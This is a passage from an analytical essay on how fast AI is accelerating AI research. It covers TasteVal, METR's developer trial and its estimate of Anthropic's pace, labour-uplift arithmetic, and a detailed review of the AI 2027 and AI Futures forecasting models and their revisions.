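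The finding is relevant to *σ* because, if the most valuable ideas need large experiments, a million extra researchers with no extra chips would spend much of their time waiting. But the study does not provide a value for *σ*, and there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, what counts as a large experiment changes as computing power grows. AI companies have so much more computing power than in 2012 that an idea which once needed a leading laboratory's whole supply may now need a tiny share of its current supply. Second, past discoveries depend on what researchers looked for. While chips were getting cheaper every year, researchers had little reason to learn as much as possible from small experiments, as automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have to.

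### Choosing experiments well

A company can also get more from the same chips by running better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems choose them. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI writes and runs the code, and it is the same one for every system tested, so programming skill should not affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

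Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same AI programmer but without AI advice on what to try. They compared the AI with the best human attempt at each task. If an expert finished with a score after 40 hours and an AI reached that score after 20, the AI would count as twice as efficient with experimental computing power. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

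In the standard model, this efficiency multiplies *E*, the computing power for experiments. If *E* has a weight of two-thirds, a company whose experiments became 2.3 times as efficient would make progress 2.3^(2/3), or about 1.7, times as fast with the same chips. More importantly, Ho and Whitfill cut *r* to a third because they assumed *E* would stay fixed during a software explosion. If AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments, the effective value of *E* rises even with a fixed number of chips, and the cut is too large.

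Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since, while the quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Efficiency can grow faster than quality because progress on a task slows towards the end of an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the last 5%. An AI that does only slightly better at every stage could then match the expert's final score in about half the time. A forecaster who needs a value for *E* should use the efficiency measure, but the nearly fivefold difference between the two current doubling times is a reason not to treat the recent rise in efficiency as a general acceleration in research ability.

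It is harder to tell from TasteVal whether AI can have new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted. Some followed a known recipe, others combined or modified known methods, and none contained an invented component. None of the human experts' submissions contained one either, so a single chip and 40 hours may be too little to produce an invention. The result therefore doesn't clearly support the apple-picking model, in which AI gathers only the easier improvements.

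Unlike most research, the tasks also come with a quick and reliable score. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. An older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the AI because the experts had worked with a visible score. Still, the drops suggest that the advantage of 2.3 could shrink or disappear in work where researchers have to invent their own measure of success.

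One of the side experiments comes close to a test of *σ*. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, which adds labour without adding chips. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiments, at a 53% higher total cost. This is consistent with thought partly replacing experiments, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so it is also consistent with no effect. In another side experiment, they asked models to predict experimental results, since an experiment doesn't need to be run if its result is already known. The best predictions closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the limit set by random variation. At the recent rate of progress, models would not close 90% of the gap until 2030.

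Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into two existing models to see what they imply for takeoff. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, raises effective research input by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated the actual effect at about 9%, without counting skill at choosing experiments. TasteVal's doubling time implies that each point adds about 16% to the effective supply of experiments. If AI did all the research, this would make algorithmic progress self-sustaining for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the other inputs.

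But if a third of research spending still went to people, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's research budget at about one-third staff and two-thirds computing power, so the loop probably could not yet sustain itself at a company like that if most of its computing power goes to experiments. With the same doubling time, better research taste alone produces a singularity in 88% of runs of the AI Futures Model, a detailed simulation of takeoff, up from 51%. Both calculations assume that skill on one chip improves at the same rate as skill at running a large laboratory, and Jaffe and Sherburn call them naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

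### Felt speed and measured speed

Most evidence on AI's help with research concerns people's productivity, which people judge poorly. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 issues in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the issues on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those issues, but afterwards they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

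The trial's result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR later wanted to measure the effect of newer systems, but Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, reports that a randomised trial was impossible because developers preferred to use AI. The people least willing to work without AI are probably those it helps most, so a trial with the remaining volunteers would understate the gain.

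METR has since had to rely more on surveys. In one published in May (METR 2026), participants reported that AI made their work a median of three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The figures differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. With AI, a researcher might spend ten minutes building an elaborate chart that would have taken five hours by hand. That is a 30-fold speed-up, but if the chart was worth only 15 minutes of the researcher's time, the gain is five minutes.

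Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, their median estimate in February 2026 was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and their average estimate for the later Mythos model was a fourfold gain. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true figure for Mythos was about 1.6-fold. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in the trial, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to different people using much better AI.

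### From labour uplift to pace

Even a perfect measure of *labour uplift*, which is how many times more productive AI makes research staff, would not be a measure of the pace of progress. Research also needs experiments. In the simplest version of the standard model, where *σ* is 1 and extra labour doesn't duplicate work, the conversion is

pace = (labour uplift)^*α* × (increase in computing power for experiments)^(1 − *α*)

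Both sides are relative to their historical trends, and *α* is the weight of labour. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give an *α* of about a third. Greenblatt uses 0.55. If computing power stays on its trend, the second factor is 1 and the results are:

| Labour uplift | Pace if *α* = 1/3 | Pace if *α* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
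| 4.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

If labour has an exponent of one third, making staff 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress only 1.2 times, while speeding up progress 1.7 times takes 4.9 times the labour. Confusing a 1.7-fold gain in productivity with a 1.7-fold gain in the speed of progress therefore misstates AI's effect on staff productivity by a factor of almost three.

Kwa's note shows how much theory is needed even to estimate labour uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. If the elasticity of substitution *σ* between code and other work is 1, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.8.

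The result changes little with other values of *σ*. If *σ* is 0.5, code is a poor substitute for other work, and researchers will have moved most of their coding time to other tasks. To explain the eightfold rise in code, AI must then have made an hour of coding 23 times as productive, and the uplift is about 2.8. If *σ* is 2, researchers will have moved time towards coding, an hour of coding need be only 4.8 times as productive, and the uplift is about 2.9. This stability is partly luck, since the effects cancel out best when code output rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4.

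Kwa's model can't correct for code that is longer or less useful than before. In METR's trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central value, 1.83, reduces it to 4.4-fold and lowers the uplift from 2.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

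### Shares of work and rates of success

Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 is also easy to misread. Suppose that this work used to take 26% of the staff's time, that it now costs nothing, and that the staff move to the other 74%. If research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, output can rise at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

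With labour at a third of research input, a 1.35-fold labour uplift makes progress about 1.1 times as fast.

Fixed proportions are the most pessimistic assumption. If extra work on the automated tasks can partly replace work on the others, unlimited AI labour on 26% of tasks would raise output up to 2.2-fold, given the *σ* of 0.61 that Tadepalli borrowed for research tasks. The 26% also leaves out AI's help with much of the work that people still lead. But if AI takes on many small jobs that nobody did before, its share of the work rises without saving anyone time. A forecaster would need to know how Anthropic's staff spent their hours before and after the automation, and what the AI's supervisors now have to do.

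OpenAI published a success rate instead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. The average time per task is then

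0.75 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.4 hours

so the person gets through such tasks about 1.3 times as fast. At March's success rate the average would have been 3.1 hours, slightly worse than not using the agent. If explaining and checking took an hour and three-quarters, handing over the task would still waste time in October. Success also varied a great deal by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The effect on research therefore depends on which of these was holding it up.

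### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Measuring the pace of progress directly would be simpler. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR tried to do this at Anthropic, at the company's invitation. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on test results, training runs, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers.

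The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. To detect an acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

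METR put the break at October 2025 and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after it as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of date can matter even more when few models come after it. In April, Anthropic's own analysis gave a ratio of 1.86 with the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 with the break at the next model, Opus 4.6. METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

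METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. "Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year. As with chess ratings, a point near the top of the scale may not be worth as much to research as one lower down.

METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and guessed about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI, for example, found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and linked it to reasoning models, which companies could have developed without much help from AI.

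If AI caused 80% of the speedup to a 1.9-fold pace, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With labour at a third of research input and experiments on their old trend, that speedup requires a 4.9-fold labour uplift. This is more than even Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring, and far more than the 1.35-fold limit calculated from the 26%. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, the required uplift is only 2.6-fold, close to Kwa's central estimate. METR's result is therefore much easier to believe if labour matters more than its share of OpenAI's budget suggests. AI may also have improved the choice of experiments, as one would expect from TasteVal, and the formula does not count that improvement as labour.

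A company might also have run more experiments than its old trend implied. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, because ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Suppose that labour and experimental computing power both rise to 1.9 times their trend levels. With Greenblatt's weights, progress is then 1.9 times as fast, whereas the extra labour alone would have made it 1.4 times as fast. In this example, AI labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration, which is consistent with Tadepalli's finding.

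The same doubling of pace could therefore come from a 1.9-fold labour uplift with many more chips, or from a 3.2-fold uplift with no additional chips. The difference matters for a software intelligence explosion, which would have to happen without extra chips. Anthropic's figures for computing power used in experiments, as distinct from training, would help distinguish the two cases. If METR saw such figures, Anthropic may have redacted them. The company said its redactions were meant to avoid speeding up other developers.

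The question also affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the increase better than computing power does. Anthropic's public risk report in August said the effect of AI was "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, and Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. The case that it has is weaker if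 Tadepalli is right about the cause of the increase.

A threshold that counts only AI's contribution could also miss much of the danger. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, progress would be about five times as fast, but AI labour would account for only a factor of two.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The report led many forecasters to expect an earlier takeoff. But a doubled pace is compatible with *r* above or below 1. To learn about *r*, METR would have to repeat the measurement and check whether the pace keeps rising after accounting for growth in staff and chips.

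### Naam's comparison with real work

In September 2026, Naam objected to time horizons because they come from benchmarks with clear answers. Naam had found that extrapolated time horizons were 33 to 41 times as long as the ones in OpenAI's and Google's internal records. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace also comes from benchmarks with clear answers, so it is open to the same objection.

OpenAI's later figures support the direction of Naam's argument. If the odds of success halve when the length of a task doubles, a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks corresponds to a time horizon of roughly two and a half hours. METR's figure for the best system was about 40 hours, or about 16 times as long. By the same rule, the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October means that the time horizon doubled about one and a half times in seven months, or once every 4.6 months. METR's doubling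 time was 3.6 months, so the gap seems to be growing, as Naam found, though staff may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

A gap of 33 to 41 times is only about five doublings, which take 18 months at 110 days each, or nearly two years at the slower rate in OpenAI's figures. Naam's ratios therefore don't rule out a takeoff, but they are a good reason to forecast a later date for AI that could run research projects by itself. They are much weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research today. An AI that can reliably do only one-hour jobs could save a lot of time if researchers can divide most of a project into such jobs, but very little if they can't. To turn Naam's ratios into a pace of progress, a forecaster would need to know how research hours divide between short and long jobs.

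## A detailed forecasting model tested against events

Turning such measurements into a date requires combining a trend, a feedback loop and a guess about how capable AI must become before it can do research without people. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published such forecasts since April 2025. Its repeated revisions are an unusually full record of how a detailed forecast changes in response to new evidence.

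Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) began with a story, *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who leads the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting tournament. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people talked about AI possibly taking over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like.

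The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the events in the story, but their median dates were somewhat later. These two views are consistent. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest over the next several decades, with less than 20% on any one year, 2027 is the most likely year even though the events will probably happen after it.

### How the 2025 model worked

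Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, wrote a simulation to support the story's dates. The clearest account of it comes from a critic. In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the roughly 300 lines of code. The simulation forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will exist, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two versions works like this:

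1. Start with the time horizon of the best AI in early 2025. The model uses METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate, and sets it at 15 minutes.
2. Choose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real work.
3. Choose how long the first doubling takes. The central estimate was 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9.
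4. Calculate when the time horizon reaches the threshold, and add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Bring the date forward to allow for AI's help with research.

The computer repeats this calculation many times, each time drawing inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges, to produce a spread of dates.

The forecasters also had to choose a functional form. They gave about a 40% chance to an exponential, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The total for infinitely many of them is

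4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

All the doublings together therefore take ten times as long as the first one. If the first doubling starts in April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029.

The starting point has no effect on that date. The table gives the number of months needed to reach each forecaster's threshold, before any allowance for AI's help:

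| Starting time horizon | Doubling time | To 1.5 months | To 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | constant | 45 | 73 |
| 15 minutes | 10% shorter each time | 29 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | constant | 206 | 234 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10% shorter each time | 45 | 45 |

If each doubling takes the same amount of time, an AI that can manage only 15 nanoseconds of work is more than 13 years further from the goal than one that can manage 15 minutes, but if each doubling is faster than the last, the difference is no more than 16 months. When a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond starting point in the real code, the median date moved to 2035 because some of the runs were exponential, but the most common date was still the middle of 2026.

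Step 5 makes every curve steeper. The model assumes that the speed of software progress rises from *m*₀ at the start to *m*₁ when the superhuman coder arrives:

speed of software progress = *m*₀ × (*m*₁/*m*₀)^(share of the distance covered)

The model then averages this speed with 1, because AI's help does not increase the supply of chips. The central value of *m*₀ was 1.1. If *m*₁ were 5, software progress would be 2.3 times as fast halfway to the threshold, and overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast, the average of 2.3 and 1. The model applies this speedup to its "exponential" runs too, so they grow faster than exponentially.

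Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the second version, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with a guess at when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed for the time horizon to reach about half a month, a lower threshold than the first version's, and guesses at how long the remaining obstacles will take, such as working on much larger bodies of code. At the central values, the time-horizon stage takes about 18 months and the obstacles another 24.5. The model then shortens the total to account for AI's help with research, without which Lifland's median date would have been four years later.

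### What titotal found

A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date can still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts. But using one requires evidence for that particular curve, and titotal thought the model's authors had very little. One of their arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. If so, the older models were finished well before their release dates, and the recent improvements took longer than those dates suggest, which would make the recent trend slower, not faster. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

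Their better argument was that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones might be about half as hard as going from hour-long tasks to week-long ones, because year-long projects need few skills that week-long ones don't. Each step is five or six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the 10% figure follows from the claim, but the claim is a guess. People learn to run year-long projects through years of experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from than of short ones.

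Most of the other inputs were also judgements, and the original model treated two of the most important as certain. Every run started at exactly 15 minutes, and whenever doubling times shrank, each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the last. The rate of shrinkage matters much more than the starting point. If it were 15%, all the doublings would fit into 30 months instead of 45.

Setting the model's present speed to a sensible value also did not ensure that the rest of its curve was sensible. titotal ran the equation in step 5 backwards and found it implied that AI was already making progress 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by 3–30%. The equation could match both that estimate and the present speed of 1.1 only if a superhuman coder sped up research just 1.17 times, which would make the coder nearly useless.

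In the second version, a chart showed an S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, with AI matching the best human score in 2026 or early 2027. But the authors had guessed the curve's ceiling. When the ceiling was also estimated from the data, the fit suggested that AI scores were already close to their maximum. More importantly, the simulation didn't use the curve at all, only dates that each forecaster had entered directly. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the fit had "informed" these dates. The write-up listed them in a table, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have thought the benchmark data produced them.

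Finally, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting METR's data, in some cases by finding reasons to ignore the early models. They reach the two thresholds at very different dates:

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s shrinking doublings, with AI's help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
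| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 10 hours | never | never |

METR had only 11 data points at the time, and the curve in the second row has at least six adjustable numbers. A good fit would therefore have been weak evidence for it, and the curve did not fit well.

Events have since ruled out the two fastest curves. They required a time horizon of about 250 working hours at 80% reliability by mid-2026, but in November the best system had a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is now around ten hours. METR's long-run exponential would have given less than two hours, and the 2024–2025 rate more than 30. This estimate lies between those two projections, which reach a 1.5-month horizon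 four years apart.

The same rough figure fits part of the original model better than the whole. Starting from 15 minutes, 19 months of growth gives about five hours if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, and about nine if it shrinks. The curve reached 250 hours by mid-2026 because the model also included an allowance for AI's help.

### What Lifland conceded and what he could defend

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and he promised several changes. He also conceded that a widely shared graph of *AI 2027*'s "prediction" did not come from the model. After comparing the graph with model runs that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it was not representative. The graph's caption also misdescribed the model by saying that each doubling was 15% easier.

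His revised model, released in June 2025, allowed for uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink. It moved the median date in his preferred version about two years later, to 2030. But it gave a roughly 90% chance that doubling times would start to shrink at some point, though there was little new evidence about when.

The authors also argued in their defence that critics had concentrated on the simpler model instead of the one the authors preferred. This answers only some of the objections, because the preferred model uses the same time-horizon calculation and the same equation for AI's help. It depends less on the shape of the curve, but only because it replaces part of the curve with guessed durations.

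Lifland and titotal disagreed more deeply about whether such a model is worth building. Writing down every guess at least shows other people what to dispute, whereas nobody can check whether the guesses behind "probably around 2030" are consistent. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's prose, had argued along these lines in a 2013 essay, "If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics". Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise hoped that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. The critique is good evidence for this view, because nobody could have run an unwritten hunch backwards to 2022 and found that it contradicted its author's other opinions.

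Equations and charts can also make guesses look like findings. The unused RE-Bench curve, for example, made a personal judgement look like a measurement. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks, and few of them can have read the code. According to titotal, some people were making life decisions based on the forecast. The remedy is to label models better rather than build fewer of them. A table that separated measured inputs from judged ones would have kept the model's benefit and removed much of its false authority.

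Publishing a model also doesn't make its structure right. In titotal's view, decisions should rest on models with a strong theoretical justification or a good record against data, and this one had neither. No takeoff model could have met that standard in 2025. This supports titotal's advice to choose plans that work under many forecasts, but planners still need some idea of how likely an early takeoff is.

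### The successor and its revisions

In December 2025, the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how it simulates the whole path from today's systems to superintelligence. The model's first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point was lower.

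In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. By July, more data had raised the figure to about 75%.

The forecasts were already getting shorter again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, based on METR's updated tasks and several new models. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That single judgement removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each accounts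 for over six months, or roughly a third of the change in the date.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost confidence in this way of setting the date, and wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether each doubling should take less time than the last. Both problems were among the main criticisms titotal had made 14 months earlier.

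Their new favourite input was *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the amount above 1. If uplift is 2 and that amount doubles every six months, uplift will be 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 9 after 18 months. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current uplift was 2. Coding uplift is closer than a time horizon to what matters for takeoff, but the forecaster still has to judge which uplift would count as full automation, and the data on its trend are much poorer.

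### A result with odds of less than one in 25

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace on 5 November. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, the August forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%.

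A rough calculation shows why the chance was so small. Suppose researchers did nothing but write code, and AI doubled their output. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). To reach 1.7 times, AI would have to more than double coding output, and raise it further still if it helps less with other work.

The authors' response was to forecast the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher* in several ways. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of the methods just continue a recent trend:

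| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in research speed-up per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an acceleration | during 2027 |
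| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, leaves out any further acceleration from automation, as do the extrapolations of staff reports and of Anthropic's automated work. The authors see this as a reason to expect earlier dates, though they warn that self-reports may be too optimistic. The methods agree fairly well, but they draw heavily on figures from one company over a single year, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

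All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They also give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave even the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Keeping the runs that fit

The authors got the February 2027 date by *filtering* runs of their existing model. They ran it with its input ranges unchanged, discarded the runs that did not match METR's figure, and looked at when the remaining runs produced a superhuman AI researcher. In the median remaining run, AI's research taste had matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

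Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from data because it is the same as updating the probabilities of the inputs by Bayes's rule, provided that the model's equations are right. But if the result had less than a 4% chance, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs remain, all from an extreme end of the input ranges. The forecast then depends on combinations of inputs that the authors had thought unlikely.

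A surprise this large is also evidence against the model as a whole, and filtering can't take that into account. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and 20% confident in some rival that gave it a 30% chance. After the result, the probability of the rival is

(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 65%

The forecaster should now rely mostly on the rival, but filtering only rearranges probabilities within the original model.

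Filtering also treats METR's figure as certain, although METR thought the overall pace could be as low as 1.3. If the pace was 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress only 1.24 times as fast, which would have been far less surprising. A forecaster who thought a high value very unlikely and then gets a high but imprecise measurement should suspect that the true value is somewhat lower.

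Adding the condition that the speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026 moved the forecast later. This condition removed many of the runs that reached 1.7 in November, because they had been below 1.2 in May and were accelerating very quickly. Since one earlier estimate changes the forecast so much, the forecast should become more reliable as METR or others repeat the measurement.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that AI was already speeding up coding almost as much as an Automated Coder would, even though companies still needed their engineers. The filtered runs suggest that AI may instead have become better at choosing experiments. Further gains in coding speed should stop helping research once coding is no longer the bottleneck, whereas choosing experiments better lets researchers learn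 more from the same chips.

The direction of the error is a problem for both sides of the 2025 argument. The original model overestimated how much AI had helped in the past, and the authors were right to correct that. But the correction also lowered their forecast of AI's help in the following years, and that forecast proved too low. By their calculation, a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Yet if measurable progress had stayed at 75% of the story's pace, it would have been about five months behind by then. The story can't be a good guide to both measures, and nobody has explained why they diverge.

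The published probability in the August forecast made the surprise measurable. Without it, the forecasters could have persuaded themselves in November that they had half expected something like this, and critics could have accused them of moving the date whenever the mood changed. But the model did not prevent the surprise, because its most important input was a judgement about how much AI was helping at the time. Anthropic's staff had reported much larger gains in the spring. The forecasters had good reason to discount such reports after METR's trial with developers, but a more elaborate simulation would not have helped them decide by how much.

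### Where other forecasters stood in November

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argued that the revision was overdue, and that anyone who had listened to OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports about their own pace should have changed their forecast months earlier. He still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating that outcome as the default.

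Tom Davidson also took a more moderate view. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the date at which AI fully automates its own research from the question of whether progress then keeps accelerating. The finding was strong evidence for an earlier date, but only moderate evidence for an explosion, which depends on three links:

- *From more capable AI to more research labour.* Capability scores had risen by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and the increase in labour was much larger than Davidson would have expected from that. This link is much stronger than he had thought.
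- *From more labour to more research overall.* Progress doubled although training runs did not grow faster, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. It does not test the more plausible view that chips will limit the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- *From more research to more capable AI.* Some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI's help, which suggests that progress was easier to make than forecasters had believed.

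Davidson concluded that an explosion "could still go either way". That conclusion fits the evidence better than a single revised date, because people were still doing much of the research that METR measured.

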